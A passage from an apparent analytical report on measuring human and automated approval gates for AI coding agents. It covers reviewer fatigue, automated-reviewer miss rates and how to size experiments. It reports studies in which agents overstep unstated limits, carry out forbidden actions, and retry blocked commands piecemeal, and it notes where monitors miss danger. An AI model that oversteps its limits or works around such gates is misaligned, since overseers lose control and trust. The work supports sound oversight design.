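A human gate may work best when the reviewer knows the project well, but neither Anthropic's tester study nor AmPermBench measures this case. Anthropic's testers lacked that knowledge, and AmPermBench had no human reviewers. A developer who knows which jobs belong to colleagues could refuse a cancellation that would look fine to an outsider, if they are still reading the prompts.

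Clearer instructions may remove many of these requests before anyone has to review them. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a benchmark of vague instructions for similar maintenance work, agents overstepped at least one limit in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. Yang and colleagues then reran 128 tasks on each of three agents with the rules stated, and none of the 384 runs produced an out-of-scope proposal. Clearer instructions leave a gate fewer errors to stop, so the company should improve them before measuring the gate.

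### What wrong refusals cost

The effect of a wrong refusal ranges from a few seconds' delay to an abandoned task. Anthropic says that when its automated reviewer wrongly blocks an action, the agent usually finds another way after one retry. In the worked example, the agents find another way after three of the five wrong refusals and abandon the other two tasks. The company finishes 198 tasks instead of 200, and throughput falls from 20.7 tasks an hour to 20.5, ignoring the time spent on retries.

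*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* measures how much harmless work is lost to an automated gate that tracks where an agent's data came from. For one of the two agents tested, the gate cut successful attacks from 52 to 6 in 120 runs. In 120 harmless runs, it reduced completed tasks from 104 to 100. The completion rate for harmless tasks fell further, to 76.7%, when the gate had an incomplete record of the agent's earlier actions and blocked whatever it couldn't assess.

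Retries inflate the count of wrong refusals, just as they inflate the count of catches. After the reviewer in AmPermBench blocked a command to restart several services, the agent often tried to restart them one by one, which added several more wrong refusals for the same task. A company should therefore base the price of wrong refusals on the tasks that the agent failed to finish or finished late, rather than the number of blocked commands.

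### A safeguard that delayed treatment

Medicine has a precedent for a gate that causes harm while working as intended. Hospital software warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations, but doctors override many of the warnings. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a stronger alert at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia. It covered warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which can increase warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. The alert essentially prevented doctors from prescribing the two together, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016).

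The trial randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the new alert or to standard practice. *The CPOE patient safety dogma is gradually coming apart at the seams* (2010), a post on a physician's blog, describes standard practice as a phone call from a pharmacist, so the trial compared the alert with another safeguard. Penn Medicine reports that 342 of about 8,826 prescriptions triggered an alert. Clinicians abandoned the order in 111 of 194 cases with the new alert (57.2%) and in 20 of 148 cases under standard practice (13.5%). The new alert therefore led clinicians to abandon about 85 more orders than they would have under standard practice in the same 194 cases.

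The university's review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients in the alert group had received urgent treatment late, two of them the antibiotic and two warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, although Penn Medicine says none of the four was harmed.

The trial's main measure counted an order as a success if the clinician didn't enter it again within ten minutes. This treats every abandoned order as an error caught, even if the patient needed both drugs and a doctor could have managed the risk. The measure also doesn't show how many bleeds the alert prevented, so we can't weigh the 85 orders against the four delays. The researchers learned about the delays only because they were also watching for unintended effects. Many studies of such alerts are weaker still. *The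 Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that only two of 13 randomised trials concealed which group the next participant would join.

An approval gate can cause the same kind of harm by delaying an action it later approves. If an agent asks at 6 p.m. to withdraw a faulty software update and the reviewer approves at 9 the next morning, the log shows a correct approval, but customers have had a broken product for another 15 hours. The company should record the damage from long waits as a separate harm of the gate. Before the experiment, it should also decide how much of this damage it will accept and give someone who isn't running the experiment the authority to stop it.

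## Comparing the gate with narrower and automated ones

So far the worked example has compared its gate with no gate, a choice few companies face. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six settings for Claude Code, ranging from asking before most edits and commands to asking about almost nothing. Even the loosest, meant for isolated machines, normally prompts before a command that would delete a critical folder.

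Users also loosen their gates. In its August announcement, Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. A company may therefore have gates on fewer commands than it thinks, so it should check its users' settings before it measures anything.

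Some engineers use different gates for different work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes several at companies that use Claude Code. One at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses automated review for all his coding, but checks each review Claude writes of a colleague's code before it goes out. Another, at the software company Gusto, goes back to checking every tool call by hand when he works on production systems. These are a vendor's customer stories, but they show that in practice companies choose how much to ask people about and for which actions.

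### Several gates on one batch

Suppose the company in the worked example tries five arrangements on its 200 tasks. The first is the gate used so far, which holds every action that affects anything outside the agent's workspace. The second is a narrower gate that holds only deletions, payments and messages to outsiders, which make up 100 of the 300 requests and include four of the six harmful ones. In the third, the reviewer approves each task's plan, which takes two minutes to read. In the fourth, the reviewer spends three minutes approving each finished output while the agent starts its next task. In the fifth, an automated reviewer reviews each of the 300 requests in about three seconds and passes 12 to a person.

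The numbers of harmful actions stopped are invented. The throughput figures come from the same formulas as before and leave out wrong refusals.

| Arrangement | Requests to people | Reviewer minutes | Harmful actions stopped, of 6 | Tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Automated review with escalation | 12 | 12 | 3 | 29.4 |
| Risky actions only | 100 | 100 | 4 | 26.5 |
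| Plans | 200 | 400 | 1 | about 20 |
| Finished output | 200 | 600 | 2 | 20 |
| Every action | 300 | 300 | 4 | 20.7 |

To draw a cost curve, the company plots requests sent to people on the horizontal axis and harmful actions stopped on the vertical axis. It then connects the arrangements that no other arrangement beats, which here are no gate, automated review and the gate on risky actions. The gate on every action is not on the curve because it stops the same number of harmful actions as the narrower gate but sends 200 more requests.

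The slope of the curve shows the tradeoff at each step. The first 12 requests bring three catches, and the next 88 bring one more. Compared with automated review, the gate on risky actions therefore requires 88 more requests and lowers throughput by 2.9 tasks an hour to stop one more harmful action. One catch out of six could easily be luck, so a real curve needs planted errors.

Requests are convenient to count, but the count can mislead when some take longer to read than others. Approving plans produces a third fewer requests than approving every action, yet it takes 100 more minutes of the reviewer's time and slows the batch about as much. Approving finished outputs never makes an agent wait, but the reviewer can read only 20 an hour, so the batch can't finish any faster than that. A second plot with reviewer minutes on the horizontal axis would show both problems. A separate curve for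 the most severe actions would also help, since the plan gate's single catch might be the deletion of the production table.

The company can use the log from the widest gate to find which of the 300 requests a narrower policy would have sent, without a new run. This gives the narrower gate's horizontal position. Its vertical position is harder to determine, because someone who reads 100 requests may read them differently from someone who reads 300. Testing plan approval always requires new runs, since a revised plan changes everything the agent does afterwards.

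Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report figures from a deployment inside OpenAI, in a snapshot they describe as illustrative. Of 10,000 actions by Codex agents, 9,280 ran inside a sandbox without review. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user under manual approval. An automated reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. The agent found a safer way after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so users received three requests instead of 720. The snapshot doesn't count harmful actions, so it can't show how many ran inside the sandbox or were approved by the reviewer.

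### Moving along the curve with one setting

An automated reviewer that gives probabilities can produce a whole curve by itself. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small model to give each proposed action a probability for running it, asking a person and refusing it. If refusal is the most probable, the model refuses. Otherwise, it divides the probability of running by the sum of the probabilities of running and asking, and runs the action if the result reaches a threshold. With probabilities of 0.6 for running, 0.3 for asking and 0.1 for refusing, the result is 0.67, so the model runs the action at a threshold of 0.5 and asks a person at a threshold of 0.8.

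Raising the threshold produces more needless questions and fewer actions that run without a needed question. Judging a gate takes both error rates, just as it takes both catches and wrong refusals. DeepSeek-V3, tested for comparison, asked needlessly in only 3.7% of the cases where it should have gone ahead, but it ran more than 57% of the actions it should have asked about.

About a third of the actions in this test called for a question. That share is probably far lower in everyday work, so the number of requests per batch would differ there. The curve also counts every question as a success, even though the person asked may answer wrongly.

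A company that picks a threshold from such a curve should check it on actions it did not use to draw the curve. Li (2026), in *Fast Models, Slow Evidence*, set thresholds for two fast screening models so that they would miss 5% of the cases needing attention. On fresh data, the models missed more than 5% in about half of the trials. For tasks with only 100 to 200 such cases, they missed at least 10% to 17% in the worst one in twenty trials, depending on the task.

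### When more requests lead to fewer catches

A wider gate can stop fewer harmful actions than a narrower one, but only if the reviewer is less careful with some requests than with others. Reviewers have limited time and attention, and they may begin to approve by habit after a long run of harmless requests. Reviewing a harmless action can therefore leave the reviewer with too little attention for a later, harmful one.

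Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this effect using 125 agent actions that he labelled himself. He judged 42 of them safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 bad enough to block. A language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and every action above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, r, is the chance of stopping a dangerous action after n requests:

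r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests the reviewer can handle without tiring. The reviewer catches every problem up to that point. Each further request lowers the chance of catching a problem by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, for example, the reviewer reaches this minimum at the 65th request.

Turan then varied the threshold to find the share of actions sent to the reviewer that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

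| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending the reviewer fewer actions helps because the lowest-scoring ones are more often safe. Leaving them out lets a few dangerous actions run without review, but the reviewer is less tired when checking the other dangerous ones.

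Turan assumed the reviewer fatigue in this simulation and measured no human reviewers. He says the result follows from that assumption. If his formula is applied to the worked example with a capacity of 50, a reviewer who gets all 300 requests would have an average reliability of 39% and stop 2.3 of the six harmful actions. With the narrower gate, average reliability would be 76%, and the reviewer would stop 3.0 of the four harmful actions that arrive. But if each extra request lowered reliability by 0.2 percentage points instead of two, the wider gate would stop 4.7 and the narrower one 3.9. Choosing the safer gate therefore requires knowing the real rate of decline.

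The best shares of 64% to 72% don't apply to ordinary work either. Two thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous by his labels, compared with 2% of the requests in the worked example. A good risk score would let a company with so few harmful requests send a much smaller share to people. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, whereas a real one takes breaks and goes home. It starts out perfect too, but Anthropic's 1,053 testers missed most dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

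A company can measure its own curve by planting errors at random points in the queue and recording how many requests the reviewer has already handled that day.

Turan also tested how far judgments of risk depend on the judge. He had a language model label the same 125 actions in three roles, as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strictly compliant reviewer. Agreement between the roles was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model labeled 87 actions safe as the pragmatic reviewer and only 45 as the cautious one. Some disagreement was built in because Turan prompted the roles to have different attitudes, so the 0.52 doesn't measure how often people disagree. The result is still a reason to have several people label the batch and to draw a cost curve from each person's labels. If the same gate is best on every curve, the disagreement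 doesn't affect the decision.

### What developers say about approving actions

Two studies from the second half of 2026 asked developers how they approve actions in practice. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Respondents reported how often they approve seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files, without close review, and 64% said they often did so for at least one type.

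The shares varied with the type of action, from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. A single catch rate for the whole gate would hide such differences. A company whose reviewers check requests for secrets closely but approve internet requests with little scrutiny could plant errors in both types of request, and might find that only one part of the gate is worth keeping.

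People who are careful with code are not clearly more careful with actions. Among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference could be due to chance. But respondents who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of what changed, reported reviewing four types of action more closely. This fits the idea that reviewers do better when the request includes something concrete to check, although people who inspect diffs may be more careful in general.

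Of the developers aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after adjusting for how much and how long people had used agents. A company probably can't rely on a warning or a training course to restore attention at a busy gate, though the gap doesn't show that awareness makes people careless.

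Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. The answers suggest that how closely a person reviews the same kind of request varies with their trust in the agent, the importance of the task and time pressure. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

The easiest way to narrow a gate is to stop asking about anything people always approve. If people approve those requests by reflex, the company removes its last chance to catch an error. It should therefore label a sample of the requests before it stops asking.

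Both studies rely on self-reports, and respondents decided for themselves what "often" and "close review" mean. The studies show that inattention is common, but they can't be used to estimate the slope that Turan had to assume. Most companies also lack the records to estimate it, since only 20% of the developers in the larger survey reported logging or auditing their agents' actions.

### The time and money an automated reviewer takes

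Automated reviewers typically delay an agent by seconds, while human reviewers delay it by minutes. In tests by Wu and colleagues, Caper, the system that runs each command in a sealed container before judging its effects, took a median of 3.2 seconds to approve or block a command, and 6.4 seconds at the 95th percentile. The container added about half a second for each allowed command and 1.5 seconds for each blocked one. The model calls cost about two cents per task.

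At 3.2 seconds per request, an automated reviewer would take 16 minutes of agent time for the 300 requests in the worked example, compared with 1,800 minutes spent waiting for the human reviewer. But an automated reviewer usually checks more actions than a person would. If it checked 20 commands in every task, it would add about a minute to each 20 minutes of work and reduce throughput by 5%.

Some checks are much faster. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested small models that choose from a fixed set of answers without writing out any reasoning. One of them, Jev 1.14, took a median of 120 milliseconds and cost 46 cents per thousand requests.

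Companies can put such a fast model in front of a slower, more careful one, but this may save less money than it seems to. Li tested an earlier version of Jev as a pre-screen for a language model that judged whether requests were safe. The pre-screen cleared about a third of the requests, and Li at first reported a cost saving of 23.9%, which left out the cost of running the pre-screen on every request. Including that cost reduced the saving to 4.3%, and a stricter threshold made the pair more expensive than the slower model alone. The pre-screen still saved time, since 34% to 41% of requests got an answer in about 0.3 seconds instead of several seconds.

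The calculation changes when the slower reviewer is a person. A pre-screen that cleared a third of the 300 requests in the worked example would save 100 minutes of reviewer time for a few cents. Its main drawback would then be extra misses. In Li's test, the pre-screen added at least one miss in 47% of the trials on fresh data.

### Its wrong blocks and misses

Claude Code's automated reviewer has a fast stage and a slow one. Anthropic's engineering report of March 2026 gives error rates for each, but not how long each takes. The first stage, which answers only yes or no, blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the 52 harmful ones when used alone. Adding the second stage, which reasons about the actions the first one flags, cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. At those rates, adding it in the worked example would avoid about 24 wrong blocks and let through 0.6 more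 harmful actions, or 38 wrong blocks avoided for each additional miss. That is worthwhile if the agent recovers from a wrong block in seconds, but not if the additional miss deletes a production table.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the automated reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Asking the user is most useful in these cases, because the user knows what they meant. Anthropic says its automated reviewer is arguably a step back for anyone who carefully reviews every action before approving it.

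Better evidence can reduce both kinds of error at once. Wu and colleagues gave the same model the same conversation with and without a report of what the command had done in the container. The model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, the harmless copies of dangerous tasks, without the report and 1.0% with it. The share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm also fell, from 17.6% to 7.8%.

Beno found a similar gain from clearer rules. After he added examples and counterexamples to each rule, Jev's needless interruptions fell from 30.6% of harmless actions to 4.8%, and its misses fell from 10.7% to 1.8%. At those rates, the worked example would have about 14 needless interruptions instead of 90. The test used synthetic actions, and Beno works for Agent Approve, an agent-approval company, so a buyer should repeat the test on its own logs.

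| Automated reviewer | Tested on | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Anthropic | Real actions by staff | 17% | 0.4% |
| Codex, Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic harmful actions and real approved ones | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Codex, Yang and colleagues | Maintenance requests with unstated limits | 93% | 10% |
| Qwen Code, Yang and colleagues | Maintenance requests with unstated limits | 80% | 31% |
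| Caper, Wu and colleagues | Harm hidden inside tools | 16% | 1.0% |
| Jev 1.14 with examples, Beno | Synthetic tool calls | 1.8% | 4.8% |

Readers can't use these rows to rank the products, because each test used different actions. The two Codex rows show how much the choice of actions can change the error rate. Codex's reviewer missed about a tenth of OpenAI's synthetic cases in the spring. In the later test, which used a different model for the reviewer, it missed nearly all of the actions that broke unstated limits. When Yang and colleagues stated the limits, it missed 20% to 26%. A company that copies an error rate from a vendor's page into its own price statement could be wrong by a factor of ten.

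Error rates per action also don't show how many tasks an agent finishes. On SABER, a set of 682 coding tasks that each contain a trap, the share of runs that ended in harm fell from 19.7% with no approval step to 6.7% with Caper. The share completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 48.6%, because agents more often gave up or stopped to ask. For 200 such tasks, that is 26 fewer harmful runs and about 18 fewer completed safely. Ordinary work contains fewer traps, so both changes would be smaller.

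A wrong block can also end a run. Claude Code's reviewer hands over to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent is running unattended, Claude Code instead stops the process with the task unfinished.

At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But with a wrong-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 reviewed actions has a 10% chance of containing at least one wrong block, even if the agent never attempts anything harmful.

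Some automated reviewers can replace an action as well as block it, so they can also make a correct action worse. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026), two small open models could override another model's choices in a planning exercise, and each replaced 85 of 96 correct choices with worse ones. When a reviewer could replace a choice only by proving that it broke a rule, all 96 correct choices were kept. A company that lets an automated reviewer edit actions should count the correct actions it makes worse separately from those it wrongly blocks.

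### Do users of automated review produce more?

Anthropic says in its August announcement that Team and Enterprise customers who use automated review ship about 25% more pull requests. A gain of that size is plausible because removing the human gate in the worked example would raise throughput by 45%, from 20.7 tasks an hour to 30.

However, Anthropic doesn't say how it made the comparison, and it mentions no random assignment. People who write a lot of code with agents have the most to gain from fewer prompts, so they may be the first to adopt automated review. Suppose heavy users ship ten pull requests a week and light users ship six, whichever setting they choose. If 75% of the people on automated review are heavy users and 30% of the others are, people on automated review average 9 pull requests a week and the others average 7.2. The first group ships 25% more even though the setting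 has no effect on anyone.

The comparison group is also unclear. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start with prompts off, so many of the other users may have no gate. If so, the 25% figure is a poor estimate of manual approval's effect on throughput. Pull requests are also an imperfect measure of throughput, because an agent can split the same work into more of them, and some are never merged or are merged but need repair afterwards.

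Vorwerck also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. If agents in the worked example worked nine times longer between requests, throughput would rise by only 39%, to 28.8 tasks an hour, because they already spent most of their time working. The comparison across all users may also reflect longer tasks, which people may assign once they no longer have to stay and approve each step.

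A company could measure the effect of automated review by assigning the setting at random. With 40 teams, it could draw lots to decide which 20 start this month and which 20 start next month, then compare how many changes each group merges and keeps. It should compare all the teams as assigned, including people who switch back, because those who switch are unlikely to be typical. This comparison understates the effect when some people don't use the setting they were assigned. If 60% of the first group and 20% of the second use automated review, a true gain of 25% would appear as a difference of about 10%. Dividing that difference by the 40-point gap in use recovers the 25%, as long as the assignment affects output only through the setting people use.

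## How many tasks and planted errors the measurement needs

A batch of 200 tasks is enough to measure fairly precisely how much time a gate adds, but usually not how much harm it prevents. Every request provides a waiting time, while only the harmful ones, 2% of the total in the worked example, provide information about the catch rate.

The gate in the example adds an average of nine minutes of waiting per task. Suppose the added time varies between tasks with a standard deviation of ten minutes. The standard error is how far the measured average typically falls from the true average by chance. With 200 tasks, it is 10 ÷ √200, or 0.7 minutes. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, from 7.6 to 10.4 minutes, which corresponds to a throughput loss of 28% to 34%. Even with 50 tasks, the interval for the loss would be 24% to 37%.

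Tasks lost to wrong refusals are harder to measure. In the example, they are two of the 200, or one percentage point. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* calculates that, under plausible assumptions, the smallest difference between two models that a test of 198 questions could reliably detect is 13.2 points if each model answers each question once and 7.5 points if each answers ten times.

### When no harmful action occurs

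Suppose 300 independent actions run without a gate and none causes harm. If the true rate of harm were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The result makes rates much above 1% implausible, but 1% remains possible, and at that rate 300 actions would include three harmful ones on average.

After n independent actions without an event, the upper limit on the event rate is about 3/n (the rule of three). *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses this rule to show that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion would take about three billion clean runs. With few runs, the limit is very loose. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), which measured damage by AI agents, eight clean runs of a task were still consistent with a damage rate of up to 37%. On another task, agents caused damage in 5 of 32 runs, so a single test run would have had an 84% chance of showing no damage.

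A count of zero also depends on how thoroughly anyone looked, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns medical researchers. If a company checks only the files an agent leaves behind, it won't notice if the agent emailed a customer list to the wrong supplier.

If no harm occurs with or without the gate, the experiment can't measure the gate's benefit. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) reports no forbidden actions in 64 runs of Claude with a gate or in 64 without one. It also reports tests of Qwen3-32B, which was chosen because it had carried out forbidden actions in pilot runs. The gate cut the share of Qwen3-32B runs that ended in a violation by 56 percentage points (95% interval 28 to 84), and useful completion fell by 28 points. Testing a badly behaved agent makes the gate's effect visible but overstates the benefit for a company whose agents rarely misbehave.

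### Comparing two rates of harm

To compare the rates of harmful actions in two separate arms, p₁ and p₂, the company needs this many independent actions in each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists (the significance level). The 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size (the power).

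| Rate without the gate | Rate with the gate | Actions per arm | Batches of 300 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.67%, as in the worked example | about 1,160 | 4 |
| 2% | 1% | about 2,300 | 8 |
| 2% | 1.5% | about 10,800 | 36 |

Distinguishing 2% from 1% would take the reviewer about 39 hours in the gated arm alone. *evalci* (2026), an open-source library, does this kind of calculation and can simulate arms that use the same tasks.

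### Planted errors

Planted errors give a much faster estimate of the catch rate, because every one of them is harmful. For a catch rate near one half, the number needed for a margin of 10 percentage points is

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1² = 96

A margin of five points takes 384 planted errors. Waiting for 96 real harmful requests, instead of planting them, would take about 4,800 requests, or 16 batches. The four catches out of six in the worked example give an interval of 22% to 96% for the catch rate, which rules out very little.

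Spreading out the errors so that reviewers don't become unusually alert makes the test longer. With three errors per batch, the company needs 32 batches. Ten per batch is a reasonable compromise, because harmful requests then make up 5% of the total and the test takes about ten batches.

Planted errors don't show how many real errors there are. Six harmful requests in one batch are compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from 2 to 13 per batch. Even if the company knew that its reviewer caught exactly two thirds of harmful requests, the gate might stop an average of anywhere from fewer than two to almost nine per batch. Labelling requests from old logs narrows this range without taking any of the reviewer's time.

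### Why 540 runs can be worth 140

These sample sizes assume independent observations, which agent experiments rarely provide. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran customer-service agents without a gate on 90 tasks, three times with each of two models, for 540 runs. In 60 of them (11.1%), the agent changed a record when the rules required it to refuse. Treating the runs as independent would give an interval of 8.5% to 13.8%. Im allowed for the repeated tasks and got 6.1% to 16.5%, about as wide as 140 independent runs would give.

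Statisticians call a group of related observations a cluster. If each cluster contains m observations and any two of them have a correlation of r, the effective sample is roughly

effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 between repeated runs of the same task on GAIA, a benchmark of reasoning and tool use. With correlations in that range, running 200 tasks three times gives as much information as 235 to 375 independent runs, not 600. For a fixed number of runs, adding tasks is therefore more useful than repeating them. In one of the paper's examples, 100 tasks run four times each give a standard error 68% smaller than ten tasks run 40 times each.

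Actions within a task form clusters too. An agent that misunderstands which folder to clean may make five harmful requests in a row because of that one mistake. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* found a similar effect in a reading test with many questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the test's 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

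Decisions by the same reviewer are also correlated, because some people are more careful than others. If eight reviewers each see 12 of the 96 planted errors and the correlation is 0.1, the sample is only as informative as 46 independent decisions, and the margin of error grows from 10 points to nearly 15. Showing each error to a different reviewer would avoid this, but few companies have 96 reviewers. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, written for medical imaging research, recommends at least four readers for a result meant to apply to other readers. The worked example had one reviewer, so its catch rate describes only that person.

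A small share of reviewers often does much of the reviewing. In the data behind *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), 400 of 2,494 people made 68% of the reviews of code written by AI agents. Yan's study spread its decisions more evenly, with seven unwanted actions per person, but decisions by the same person still weren't independent. If they had been, the 483 decisions under standing rules and under approval of every action would give a margin of error of 8.7 percentage points for the difference. Yan's interval has a margin of 12 points, about what half as many independent decisions would give.

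The remedy is to analyse whole clusters. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which measures rule violations by agents, has two variants of each of 97 scenarios and calculates its intervals by resampling the scenarios. A company with many reviewers can resample reviewers in the same way. If it has only three or four, it should report each person's catch rate separately, because resampling so few people gives an unreliable interval.

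### Paired comparisons

If the experiment runs the same tasks in both arms, the company can compare the results task by task. Only the tasks with different outcomes in the two arms help to show which arm is better.

In Anthropic's test of 1,053 dangerous commands, the automated reviewer alone stopped 800 and the human tester alone stopped 6. The other 247 had the same outcome on both sides. If the two were equally good, the 806 disagreements would split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

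(|800 − 6| − 1)² ÷ (800 + 6) = 780

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The catch rates differ by 75 percentage points, with an interval of 73 to 78. Pairing hardly narrowed this interval because the automated reviewer's misses were only weakly correlated with the testers' misses.

Pairing helps more when the same tasks cause trouble in both arms. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), which tested agents on banking rules, an automated reviewer lowered the violation rate from 9.6% to 6.4%. Twenty-four episodes had a violation only without the reviewer, and four had one only with it. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time. An unpaired test of the same two rates would have given a probability of about 4%.

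A few tasks whose outcomes differ between the two arms are rarely enough to show that the gate made a difference. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) points out that 17 such tasks have to split at least 13 to 4 to be significant. Suppose the four harmful actions caught in the worked example came from four tasks, and no task went wrong only in the gated arm. Chance would produce a 4-to-0 split, in one direction or the other, one time in eight. Even if all the differing tasks favor the same arm, there have to be at least six for the result to be significant. *NeutronGym* (2026) therefore reports the two counts beside each result, so readers can see how few episodes it rests on. It also uses an exact version of McNemar's test, because the formula above is unreliable for small counts.

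Repeated runs of one task do not count as independent pairs. Im compared 150 pairs of airline runs for one model, with and without a set of automated gates, and found 11 unauthorised changes that occurred only without the gates and four that occurred only with them. Each task had three runs with the gates and three without, so Im tested the difference by randomly swapping the two sets of results for whole tasks. Chance would produce such a difference 12% of the time.

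When harm is common, a gate's benefit can be easier to detect than its loss of throughput. *Concordat* (2026) tested an agent that couldn't change a customer's records until the customer confirmed. Under pressure from customers, the standard agent broke the confirmation rule in 29 of 128 runs and the gated agent in none. The gated agent also completed fewer tasks, but the split was 13 to 6, which could be chance.

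### Rerunning only what the gate would change

A company needs fewer full runs if it repeats only the part of a task that a refusal would change. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran an agent 7,200 times without a gate and saved the sandbox's state before each risky step. They then studied two automated gates that refuse risky actions and let the agent try again. One gate would have refused an action in 14% of the runs and the other in 41%, so they had to continue only those runs from a saved state. Their estimates of harm were within 1.5 percentage points of the results of live tests. The continuations used half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to decide on both gates.

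The method should also work for human gates, since an approved action leaves the agent in the same state as it would have without a gate, only later. The method assumes that the agent doesn't know about the gate. When Zhao and colleagues mentioned a gate in the agent's instructions, the agent gave up more often than expected from the earlier runs.

### Why cost per error stopped is unstable

In the worked example, agents wait 1,800 minutes in total and the reviewer stops four harmful actions, which is 7.5 hours of waiting per action stopped. The ratio would be 10 hours with three actions stopped, 30 hours with one, and undefined with none.

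The PINCER trial planned to calculate the cost of each medication error avoided. *Protocol for the PINCER trial* explains that such a ratio may have no finite mean, so the usual formula for a confidence interval doesn't work. The trial therefore planned to use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. For a gate, the company draws 200 tasks at random from its 200 tasks, allowing repeats and keeping each task's waiting time and catches together, then calculates the ratio. It repeats both steps 10,000 times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In the example, if the four catches came from different tasks, the interval runs from about 3.5 to 33 hours.

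Drawing single requests instead of tasks would usually make the interval too narrow. *Methods for analyzing cost effectiveness data from cluster randomized trials* gives an example in which allowing for clusters widened the interval for a cost ratio by 29%.

About 2% of the draws in the worked example contain no catches. The company should count the price in these draws as infinite, because discarding them would make the gate look cheaper. If the batch had three catches or fewer, each from a different task, more than 2.5% of the draws would contain none, so the interval would have no upper limit.

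The ratio is harder to interpret when the gate is compared with something that also stops errors, because the difference in errors stopped can then be negative. In Yan's study, approval of every action took 22 seconds longer per person than automated review and stopped 0.4 more unwanted actions, or 55 seconds for each additional action stopped. But the 0.4 is uncertain, and if its interval is as wide as the one for standing rules against automated review, it runs from 0.4 fewer actions stopped to 1.2 more. Each additional action stopped takes 18 seconds at the upper end, while at the lower end people spend 22 seconds more and stop fewer. *Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* warns that a negative ratio is ambiguous, since the gate may have saved time and stopped more errors, or taken more time and stopped fewer.

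Medical researchers face the same problem with the number of patients a doctor must treat for one to benefit. *Strengths and pitfalls of NNT and NNH* describes a treatment that helps one patient in ten, with an interval from one in four helped to one in twenty harmed. Across that interval, the number of patients to treat passes through infinity, where the treatment makes no difference, so the two ends need separate labels.

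When the interval includes zero errors stopped, a company should report the added cost and the difference in errors stopped separately, each with its own interval. It should also say that the gate may stop no more errors than the comparator. If it can put a value on stopping one error, it can calculate the net benefit described in *A Tutorial on Net Benefit Regression for Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*:

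net benefit = value per error stopped × additional errors stopped − added cost

This involves no division, so it has an ordinary interval. If stopping an unwanted action is worth two minutes of a person's time, requiring approval for every action in Yan's study gains 26 seconds per person. Ignoring uncertainty about the time spent, the interval runs from a loss of 69 seconds to a gain of 121 seconds.

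### Faults that a larger sample won't fix

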